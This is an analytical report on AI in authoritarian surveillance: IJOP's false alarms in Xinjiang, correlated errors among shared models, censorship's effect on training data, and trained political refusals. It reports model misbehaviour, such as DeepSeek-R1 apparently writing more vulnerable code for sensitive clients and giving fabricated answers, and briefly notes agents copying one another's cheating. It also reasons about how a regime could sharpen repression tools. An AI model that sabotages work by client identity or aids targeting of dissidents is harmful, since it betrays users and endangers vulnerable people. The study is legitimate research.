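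The Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture, gives the authorities' reasons for holding them. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) found that officials had cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10 percent. They had not accused any of these people of committing, plotting or supporting violence. Roughly four in five of them were on the list because of a relative. One man was listed for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s, and one woman for spending a night in another town in 2013. Another woman, identified as Ms. T, was listed for "links to sensitive countries" because of four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch called it.

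Police files from Urumqi, the regional capital, show the labour behind such results. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) describes a database of nearly 250 million rows, apparently built on Landasoft software. It includes weekly police reports and minutes of neighbourhood meetings. In one week of April 2018, police in the Qidaowan neighbourhood, home to about 30,000 people, used a device to search the contents of 2,057 phones and ran face recognition on 935 people. They reported "No suspects" but still sent off 237 intelligence reports. The files also show officials trying to weed out "filler" tips, which police and citizens submitted to inflate their numbers.

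Some residents complained of having their phones searched at checkpoints three times in one night. Others switched to older phones, which held less for the police to read.

In one case in the database, IJOP issued an alert ordering police to investigate a WeChat group that was offering free travel to relatives of detainees. The police picked up one man, who had no criminal record, had never heard of the group, and had never travelled in China as a tourist. The officers wrote that they had no suspicion of him, so by their own account he was a false positive. They still confiscated his phone, assigned someone to visit and watch his household, and added a record about him to the system.

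### A failed detector or a working tool of detention

IJOP looks poor at finding terrorists in every record that has come out. Nobody outside the government knows how many real plotters it missed, so even its detection rate is unknown. The government defends the system by its results, and China's London embassy said in 2019 that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist incident. But interning hundreds of thousands of people, with checkpoints throughout the region, would probably suppress attacks however officials chose whom to intern. The government also controls nearly all information about violence there. The claimed calm is therefore weak evidence that IJOP's alerts were accurate.

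Human Rights Watch concluded that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system. If the aim was to break up religious life, foreign ties and unsupervised movement, then the alert on Ms. T was correct. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argued to ICIJ that the seeming randomness also helped, because people who do not know what will get them detained live in fear. Arrest quotas also gave officials a reason to detain people with little regard for accuracy. An official who had worked with IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that once localities had quotas, he and his colleagues took in drunkards, street fighters and lazy people and accused them of extremism.

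The second reading fits the evidence much better. Even so, the flood of tasks damaged the information the platform ran on, so it may not have worked well for its owners. The same official explained how colleagues handled a villager whom IJOP had lost track of. They went to his home, asked whether he had been working in the fields and not gone anywhere, and entered his "yes" in the app. The official put this down to conscience or tiredness. If a villager had in fact slipped away to meet somebody, the records would still show him as accounted for. False alarms on this scale can therefore create false negatives, and a superior looking at the scores would see only that the tasks had been completed.

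### The platform since 2020

The leaks that show IJOP at work date from 2017 to 2019, and later evidence is thinner. By 2020 the platform had spread into ordinary administration. Human Rights Watch found official reports that officials used its data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose Uyghurs for transfer to factories elsewhere in China. According to a procurement document from January 2020, CETC had built another IJOP for about $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which has a large Hui Muslim population. It is unclear how the police there use it.

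The authorities in Xinjiang later scaled back the visible signs of the police state, according to AP reporting cited in The China Project's *How China controls Xinjiang*, but they have kept buying surveillance equipment. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) finds that police bureaus are the main buyers of this equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and that they are acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology. The study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Xinjiang's police probably still have a system that serves the same purpose as IJOP, but purchase records don't show whether the 2017 rules still apply or how many alerts lead to detention.

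An April report by the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) describes IJOP as an AI-powered system still in use, and says that surveillance tools in Xinjiang often flag people with no human decision-maker involved. That may be true of the flagging, but in the leaked records, officials made the visits, filled in the forms and decided on detention.

China's new Ethnic Unity Law could test whether software can take over more of that work. The law forbids parents, among others, from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. To learn what families did at home, Xinjiang's authorities sent officials to stay with them. Lopez and Ottinger argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (2026) that only AI can realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad.

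### How far the lessons travel

Few governments could match Xinjiang's staffing. From 2014 it sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents regularly, about one for every 65 Turkic Muslims, in addition to the police. Qidaowan alone had 40 street-corner police stations, or one for every 750 people. A government with the same software but without this workforce could not work through the list of 24,412 names in a week. Xinjiang is therefore little evidence that automation lets a state repress people cheaply. At most it shows what software added to a very expensive campaign, and even that is uncertain because no comparable region ran the same campaign without IJOP.

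The choice of target matters as much. The authorities were willing to intern a large share of a minority that had little power to hurt them. A government that detained two-thirds of the people flagged in its own capital would soon lock up its engineers, its tax collectors and the children of its police officers. The fifth problem in Bulletin No. 14 is a small sign of this, since even in Xinjiang the Command made allowances for flagged officials and students. To police a majority population, a regime needs alerts that are mostly right, and IJOP's record gives no reason to think its rules could produce them. That record is also no guide to what current models could do with the same data, because so little of the 2017 system appears to have used machine learning.

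Some of the breakdowns seem more likely to occur in other countries too. Officers anywhere have a reason to invent answers if they have more tasks than they have time for and are scored on finishing them. Every country also has mismatched records. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which analysed some 76,000 procurement notices, judged the coordination of surveillance across China "partial at best".

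Elsewhere in China, police have had more success with the narrower task of stopping known complainants from reaching Beijing. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in the eastern province of Jiangsu who sued over the seizure of their land. More than a dozen cameras ring their house, and their train tickets, messages and calls go to the government. They have tried to reach Beijing 20 times in the past few years, and masked men have stopped them, often before they set off. The family had already complained publicly under their own names, so the police did not have to predict that they would be trouble.

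## Shared models and suppliers that make the same mistakes

Correlated errors are mistakes that several models or offices make on the same cases at the same time. They can hurt a regime even if each office errs no more often than before. IJOP applied one set of rules across Xinjiang, so a bad rule produced bad alerts in Kashgar and Hotan in the same week. Police in separate towns who rely on their own informants also make many mistakes, but seldom all about the same people.

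Suppose 30 provinces each have a 10 percent chance of missing a new protest movement. On average three of them miss it, whether they run 30 unrelated systems or 30 copies of one model. If the systems' errors are independent, the chance that all 30 miss it is effectively zero, and ten or more would miss it only about once in 2,200 movements. If every province runs the same model and the movement looks the same everywhere, all 30 miss it 10 percent of the time.

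The independent systems would look worse in most years. For 96 percent of movements, at least one province would miss the signs, and the ministry would keep dealing with local failures, though other provinces could warn it. With the shared model, every province would detect nine movements in ten. The record would look excellent until a movement came along that the model could not recognise, and then no province would raise the alarm. This can happen even if the systems are only partly shared. If half of each province's 10 percent risk comes from a common blind spot, all 30 miss together 5 percent of the time.

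### A second check that repeats the same errors

One way to cut false alarms is to have a second model recheck every alert. In the invented province from earlier, a screening model with a 99 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false positive rate raises 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. The police pass them all to a checking model with the same error rates and visit only the people both models flag.

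If the two models make errors independently, the checker keeps 98 of the 99 organisers and only about 100 of the false alerts, which raises precision from 1 percent to about 50 percent. But if the checker repeats half of the screening model's false positives, about 5,000 false alerts remain and precision is only about 2 percent. The checker would look just as accurate in both cases if tested on its own.

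| Share of false positives that the checker repeats | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 50% |
| 5% | 500 | 16% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 1% |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It also works for harmless people whom two models both flag. If the models' false-positive rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ* (0 if they are independent), the share flagged by both is:

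*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both rates at 1 percent, the first term comes to 1 person in 10,000. A correlation of 0.25 adds about 25 more in 10,000. Correlation matters more when the models' errors are rarer, and a system that scores a whole population needs errors to be very rare. With a correlation of 0.25, the province's precision would be just under 4 percent.

Correlated errors also make a second model less useful for catching organisers whom the screening model misses. If each model misses one organiser in 100 and the police act whenever either raises an alert, two independent models together miss one in 10,000. They miss one in 200 if the second model repeats half of the first one's misses.

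Officials may struggle to notice any of this, because two models that share a mistake agree with each other, just as two correct models would. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or novel case as a possible warning sign. A police officer would find that hard to do, since the models' agreement was supposed to be the reason for the visit.

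### How alike the models' mistakes are

Monoculture means that many offices rely on the same model, data or supplier. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a single crop. Much of the research concerns hiring, where many employers screen applicants with algorithms from the same few vendors (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*). Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate case by case and nothing unexpected happens. An employer who picks second from a shared ranking inherits its mistakes, whereas a separate ranking, even a slightly worse one, would add new information.

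In 2022 a team led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford University proposed that systems built from the same data or models would increasingly give the same people the same outcomes. The team's follow-up study, described in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), examined nine commercial image, text and speech models on 1.7 million data points. In every setting, the models all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than their accuracy alone would predict. When one model improved, the gains went mostly to people the other models already classified correctly.

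Language models matter most for newer police tools, and different companies train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 of them. In a test of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33 percent. In a test of 349 models on another set, the figure was 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

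The 60 percent figure cannot go into the table above, which uses the chance that the checker errs when the screening model has erred. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err. Two models could match in 60 percent of those cases and still seldom be wrong on the same question. A yes-or-no alert also has only one wrong answer, so two models that both err on it always match.

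Gorbett and colleagues come closer to what the police would need to know. They had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and found that the errors of two models had an average correlation of about 0.25. Up to 37 percent of the statements that both models in a pair accepted were false. They also tested the common advice to pair models from different families. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, mixing families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly.

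In the invented province, the same drop in correlation would raise precision from about 2.6 to 3.5 percent. A ministry that bought its checker from a rival company would still get most of the duplicated false alarms. But these correlations come from tests on general true-or-false statements, and nobody has published equivalent figures for police alerts.

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers, which could be useful to a ministry that cannot certify who is harmless. The tester gives two models a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. A police force could similarly ask two models whether a message calls for a protest and whether it doesn't. The test misses cases where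 both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, and models trained to be consistent make mostly that kind of mistake.

Running many copies of one model helps very little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the group was no more accurate than one copy alone. The effective number of independent forecasters among *N* copies is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between them. At the measured *ρ* of about 0.68, even a million copies would equal fewer than 1.5 independent forecasters. Agents that work together may also copy one another's cheating, which would make their errors more alike.

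*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for people. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. The comparison with people also needs care, because the human range came from earlier research on other questions and because Spiro measured each error as the gap between a forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1. By that measure, two forecasters who independently stayed near 50 percent on every question would have almost identical errors.

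Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' biases after ChatGPT appeared, and found none. But the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also covered skilled forecasters who were more accurate than the models, and an overworked police officer might be easier to influence.

### How serious the overlap is

Models may make some of the same mistakes only because certain questions are hard. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested gave wrong answers to 160 of more than 12,000 questions. The models could share a weakness, the questions could be very difficult, or the answer key could contain mistakes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two question sets that Kim and colleagues had used. After adjusting for question difficulty, much of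 the excess correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues warn against concluding that there is no monoculture. They had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so a weakness common to all the models makes a question look hard. When they studied only OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to be noise, but it emerged as they added other companies' models for comparison.

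A police force may make the same useless visits because its two models share a quirk or because the cases are hard, and the fix depends on the cause. A new supplier may remove a quirk, but if the messages are ambiguous to any reader, the police need another kind of evidence. A neighbour might have seen the invented organiser leave, but because she borrowed a car and left her phone at home, two models that both relied on phone and ticket records would miss her, even if rival companies had built them in different decades.

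*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that, although the models were similar, a person seldom got a bad result from all of them. Even rewording the instructions to a single model produced some variety. A regime that ran several models and followed up an alert from any of them could catch many of the targets that one model missed, but it would also get more false alarms.

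Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture does less harm in hiring than its critics suppose. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without one whether employers share one algorithm or use many. The argument also applies to a police force with a fixed number of visits to make, but not to one that visits everyone who scores above a threshold. Under that rule, an organiser avoids a visit only if she scores below the threshold in every system, which is easier when all the systems are the same.

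Two of their other points apply better here. A single model can combine the judgements of many models and do at least as well as using them separately, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is feasible in practice. One shared model is also easier to inspect, and its owner can correct a mistake everywhere at once. That would help a regime a lot, but only if someone noticed the mistake and dared to report it.

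### Which models and suppliers police forces share

The best evidence of rapid convergence is the adoption of DeepSeek, whose R1 language model came out in January 2025. By early March, 72 Chinese provincial and city governments had deployed DeepSeek, according to a count by the think tank Zhiding cited in China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. The count covers governments in general, not police forces specifically, and many of the uses were mundane. Guiyang put the model into a chatbot, a complaints hotline and emergency dispatch.

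Police forces also adopted DeepSeek. Chengdu's police connected it to their data centres, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek*, while a police station in Nanchang used it to look up the law during a family's housing dispute. Ryan and colleagues cite police in Weiyuan county, Gansu province, who said their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. In Fujian province, the prison administration uses the model to profile prisoners from their communications, family background and risk reports. The same model could therefore assess a person first for the police and later in prison.

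Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, judged that most police applications were still pilots, that officers used DeepSeek mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks, and that local policing still depended heavily on manpower. A shared error in a drafting tool may put the same wrong phrase in a thousand reports, but that is far less serious than police in 30 provinces missing a movement.

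iFlyTek is the recurring supplier in the courts and prosecutors' offices. Ryan and colleagues report that it built Shanghai's 206 System and that a subsidiary was still maintaining the system in August 2025. Defence lawyers there have the strongest reason to look for a repeated mistake, but they have no way to find one because they receive no information about the system's algorithms or data.

Rival suppliers also have to pass similar tests. A 2025 national standard requires companies that offer generative AI services in China to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. A model must decline at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. A companion set of test questions treats "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. These rules, and the censored text the models train on, could give competing models the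 same gaps. But the gaps are not identical. When Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese models with politically sensitive images, Alibaba's Qwen showed the strongest signs of censorship. DeepSeek's model showed weaker signs, perhaps because it was smaller and less capable.

Chinese policy now encourages governments to share AI models. Under the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning commission, county governments should in principle use the computing resources and models of the government above them rather than build their own. Each province is to set up a unified platform, and departments are to avoid "model silos". The listed uses include generating case reports and recommending how law-enforcement staff should handle a case.

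The guidelines name no supplier and let provinces make different choices. If officials follow the guidelines, offices within a province would tend to make the same mistakes, though mistakes could still differ between provinces. The guidelines also list cross-checking by several models as a way to catch false output. That advice is sound if the models make different mistakes, but the guidelines include no test for this.

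A list of suppliers may overstate the variety among police systems, because two products with different names can be derived from the same model. *基于大模型的公安智能预警系统研究与应用*, a 2026 paper by Zhang Zhenbo of Huawei and Cai Bin of Guangdong's provincial police, describes an early-warning system for public security. Its method includes knowledge distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger model's outputs and can pick up the larger model's mistakes.

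Police outside China share suppliers as well. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police have both used NEC's NeoFace software to match faces. If the software confuses two men in London, it will probably confuse them in Cardiff too. Each force chooses its own watchlists and deployments, which limits how often both could make the same mistake.

### When one update stops many organisations

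A fault at a shared supplier can also stop many offices from working at once. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on computers. The update made the software try to read a 21st piece of input when it had only 20, and Windows machines that loaded it crashed. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of those affected belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

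CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many machines were repeatedly crashing and restarting, and technicians had to repair a large number by hand. China largely escaped because few organisations there used CrowdStrike. A police ministry whose bureaus all depended on one Chinese supplier would have no such protection against that supplier's mistakes or a security flaw in its software.

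The outage came from ordinary programming and did not require AI. An AI model can also receive a faulty update that doesn't crash anything. If a new version stopped recognising a piece of protest slang, every bureau's screens would stay on but the number of alerts would fall, and officers might take the drop as a good sign.

Regimes can reduce this risk fairly easily. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines before it reached the rest. A ministry could do the same with a new model, and keep the old one running alongside it to see where their alerts differ. Bureaus can also download DeepSeek's models and run their own copies, which do not change until someone installs a new version. The copies would still all miss the same things, but a bad update from the company could not disable them all overnight.

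### Human services also erred together

Different offices of human security services have often made the same mistake because headquarters told them all what to find. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, ordered its stations abroad to watch for preparations for a Western nuclear attack, in Operation RYAN. Officers in London had to report signs such as lights burning late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe in the threat but sent alarming reports anyway. Moscow's own instructions had thus produced the matching warnings it received from several capitals.

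The gap between models and people may be smaller than Spiro's figures suggest. Officers who share an ideology, a training school and a fear of the same minister may make far more similar errors than independent forecasters on a website, who can say what they think. A fair test would compare a shared model with officers like these, but no such comparison exists.

Still, the KGB officers in London had private doubts, and a superior who wanted the truth could have asked them. If 30 provinces run the same model, a superior who asks each of them gets the same answer 30 times. Human reviewers may also make mistakes on different cases than the software does. Stanford HAI describes a study of 656 images of skin conditions in which three AI models tended to fail or succeed together on darker skin, while two dermatologists showed no such racial pattern. A regime that keeps experienced officers therefore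 keeps a check that another model may not provide, as long as the officers form a view before they see the software's output.

Disorganised purchasing may protect a regime in a similar way. Chinese police bureaus have bought cameras and software from many companies, and ChinaFile found that the bureaus coordinate poorly. This patchwork makes it less likely that every province will miss the same movement. The protection is weaker if the different products run on one language model, or if Beijing has told all the bureaus to search for the same signs. Officials who want a single national picture see the patchwork as a defect, because a suspect can disappear from view by crossing a provincial border.

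## How censorship spoils the data a regime's own AI learns from

People who fear punishment write less of what they think, and censors delete much of what they do write. A model trained on what remains has few examples of the speech its owner most wants it to catch. Political scientists call this the authoritarian data problem. Models from rival suppliers can share the same gaps because they learn from much of the same censored writing.

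Discussions of the problem often treat three separate effects as one. Censorship removes dissent from the text that models learn from, propaganda replaces much of it, and developers then train the model to refuse political questions. A regime can probably remove the refusals, but it has no direct way to collect opinions that nobody expressed.

### Silence and deletion

Preference falsification means saying in public what is safe rather than what one thinks. It can make a furious town look just like a fairly contented one. Suppose a share *q* of residents want the governor gone, a share *s* of those people dare to write it online, and censors delete a share *c* of their posts. If each of them writes one post, the share of residents whose complaint stays visible is:

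*q* × *s* × (1 − *c*)

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who want the governor gone | 40% | 10% |
| Share of them who dare to write it | 5% | 20% |
| Residents who write it | 2% | 2% |
| Complaints still visible after censors delete three in four | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Residents who write it once half of the discontented dare to | 20% | 5% |

A state that keeps copies of the posts it deletes can still train its AI on them, so deletion does more harm to a foreign company training on the public web. Self-censorship hides opinion from both, because people never write the posts. Suppose 2 percent of residents complain online in each of two towns. The state can count the complaints, but it can't tell which town is angrier. Then a scandal gives half of the discontented people in each town the courage to write, and the share who complain rises to 20 percent in Town A and 5 percent in Town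 B. The state can now infer that about 40 percent of Town A is discontented, compared with 10 percent of Town B.

Censorship can also distort the training data for a model that sorts posts. Developers can train such a model on old posts, labeled by whether censors removed them. If a censor overlooked a sarcastic post, the data labels it harmless. Complaints that people were afraid to post are missing from the data. When people start posting them in a crisis, the model faces a distribution shift, meaning it has to classify posts unlike those it was trained on, when the regime most needs it to be accurate.

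Rulers had trouble learning what the public thinks long before AI. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, points out that authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials can see, because they want to know what the public thinks without letting the public find out. But the opposition's ignorance can protect a ruler. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, note that heavy repression also leaves the opposition unsure how popular the dictator is. The angry residents of Town A see the same 0.5 percent of complaints and may each conclude that they are nearly alone.

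### Yang's experiment with Weibo posts

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested whether repression makes censorship software worse. According to Farrell, Yang started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a political-sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company had used. Yang reports in the abstract of *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI censors less accurately as repression increases, especially during political crises.

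Farrell writes that more data of the same kind barely improved accuracy. A larger sample reduces random error, but it still lacks what people are too frightened to write. Uncensored posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users improved accuracy significantly.

Neither Yang's abstract nor Farrell's account gives effect sizes. Their wording would fit a fall in accuracy from 95 to 93 percent, which a ministry could tolerate, or a fall from 95 to 60 percent, which it could not. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the argument but does not show that the problem could threaten a regime.

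The experiment may also understate the damage. If the company's scores served as the correct answers, it couldn't count sensitive posts that the company's own model had missed. But the experiment dates from 2023 or earlier, and newer language models depend less on labelled examples. They learn from text from much of the world, and an official can tell them in a few sentences what to look for. For explicit dissent, such as a post calling on a minister to resign, a shortage of labelled Chinese examples is probably a much smaller handicap now.

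### Official text in the training data

Propaganda adds text and crowds out other text. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang notes that Baidu Baike, the government-backed alternative to Wikipedia, has over 27 million entries, against 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China bans. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so developers have to take most of their Chinese text from an internet the government manages.

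To measure how much official wording enters training data, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this material by blocking those sites.

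The team then tested what such text does to a model. They took Llama 2 13B, a model from the American company Meta with little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. They trained one version on news the government had scripted, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first version's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction.

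After 64,000 articles, the version trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy, not an autocracy, while the version trained on ordinary web text still answered that it was autocratic. Waight and colleagues caution that nobody outside the large companies knows how closely this experiment resembles commercial training.

The pattern extends beyond China. The team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of a language's speakers, and asked commercial models political questions in that language and in English. In countries with less media freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. This is a correlation, and other differences between the countries could explain part of it. The Chinese pretraining experiment makes the training-data explanation more believable, because the researchers changed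 the training text themselves.

A regime that consults a model trained on its propaganda risks mistaking that propaganda for analysis. An official who asks why villagers oppose a dam might get an answer full of phrases from the ministry's own press releases and take it for an independent view. However, Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the models' answers were, not whether models misjudge public opinion or overlook dissent. A model trained on the official line might even be better at spotting posts that depart from it.

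### Refusals that developers train in

A model can also refuse to discuss something that was in its training data. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models BaiChuan, DeepSeek, Ernie Bot and ChatGLM refused about 60, 36, 32 and 10 percent of the time, respectively. The five models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

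False answers may be more harmful than refusals because users may not realize they are false. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu treat such answers as a sign of censorship, but acknowledge that thin training data can also lead a model to invent facts.

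Two checks tested whether missing data could explain the refusals. If it were the main cause, Chinese models should refuse far more in Chinese than in English. They refused more in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill can't explain the refusals either.

Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. It is observational, and it compares companies that differ in many ways. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, which fits the regulatory explanation. But its academic origins might account for its openness.

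A model that refuses to discuss a protest may still be able to recognise one. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests that were identical except for the setting. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity concerned China rather than a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests that only criticised the government, even if the aim was a peaceful pro-government rally. Some also refused low-risk criticism, although the models could tell it from organising. A police force could use that ability to distinguish them if it got past the refusals.

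### Whether the damage reaches ordinary work

Political training would do a regime more harm if it also made models worse at engineering or administration. The best-known evidence comes from CrowdStrike, the security company behind the faulty Falcon update. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks given to DeepSeek-R1, with 121 different descriptions of the client and five attempts at each combination. Another AI model graded the results, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 percent of the 85 cases that a human also graded.

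When CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, 19 percent of the code the model wrote had serious vulnerabilities if the instructions contained no sensitive words. That rose to 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45 percent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the program in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike tested the downloadable model directly, so a filter on DeepSeek's app can't have caused these refusals.

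The Tibet result is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from 250 responses, 68 of them vulnerable. If the 19 percent figure comes from a similar number of responses, chance alone would produce a gap that large in one or two of the 120 other descriptions. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant increases for several politically sensitive terms, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which is better evidence than a single case. But the size of the effect is unsettled. The Decoder, reporting on the same tests, gave 23 percent for ordinary requests and over 42 percent for some sensitive projects.

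The LessWrong user gersonkroiz and colleagues tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result with two trigger phrases and a neutral control, using 20 tasks and five attempts at each. They saw no noticeable difference, even after switching to simpler yes-or-no grading. They warn that their approach may be to blame, since CrowdStrike had left out many details and they had no security background. They also had only 100 responses per phrase, so a real increase from 19 to 27 percent would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. Their failure to reproduce the result is a reason to doubt it, but doesn't refute it.

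CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association then affected unrelated work. The Decoder gives another possible explanation, that there may be less good programming material connected with places like Tibet. Either could matter to the state, because a contractor building a police database for Lhasa would have to mention Tibet. But nobody has tested whether the code also gets worse when the client is the police.

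Most non-political work seems unaffected. In an interview with Rory Truex titled *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan says that Chinese models perform very well in many fields and that nobody knows how often politics interferes with other tasks. She was using DeepSeek to plan a trip to the Great Wall when the conversation reached Mao Zedong and the whole chat vanished, including ticket prices and opening times. In the same interview, Molly Roberts, a co-author of the study by Waight and colleagues, says DeepSeek sometimes refuses to analyse Chinese legal documents or gets them wrong. These legal failures matter more to the state than Pan's lost chat because Chinese courts and prosecutors already use language models for case work.

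### What a regime can do about it

The state has much better data than an outside researcher. It can require platforms to keep posts that the public can no longer see, and it can train its AI on private messages, in which people are often more candid. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about immortality after a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing how long people might live. The joke appeared on the user's computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it. A system that can block a private message can presumably also save it as a training example, although people who hear such stories may become more careful in private too.

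Developers can also pay people to label examples. TechCrunch obtained a Chinese dataset for training a language model to find sensitive content. Xiao Qiang, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called it "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates want to use such models for repression. Companies may not need to build their own censorship systems. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) analyses an automated one that a leading Chinese internet company developed and put on sale. Labelled data can reduce the shortage that Yang describes, but the labels still reflect what censors worried about at the time.

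Foreign data may help fill in what Chinese people don't dare to write at home. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes this as half of a two-way exchange, in which propaganda from autocracies reaches models in democracies and free speech from democracies improves the tools of repression. Law is more doubtful, arguing that political talk on Western platforms differs too much from the coded language on Chinese ones, and that studies have found the added data too weak to offset the bias. His view is compatible with Yang's result, since Twitter posts could improve accuracy significantly and still leave much of the gap. Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't harvest their coded phrases.

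A ministry could also give its police a model with the refusals removed, since the security assessment applies to services for the public. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers consistently differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, but those from the copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. The audit doesn't identify the cause, but it shows that a user can get answers from a version of the model without the usual political slant.

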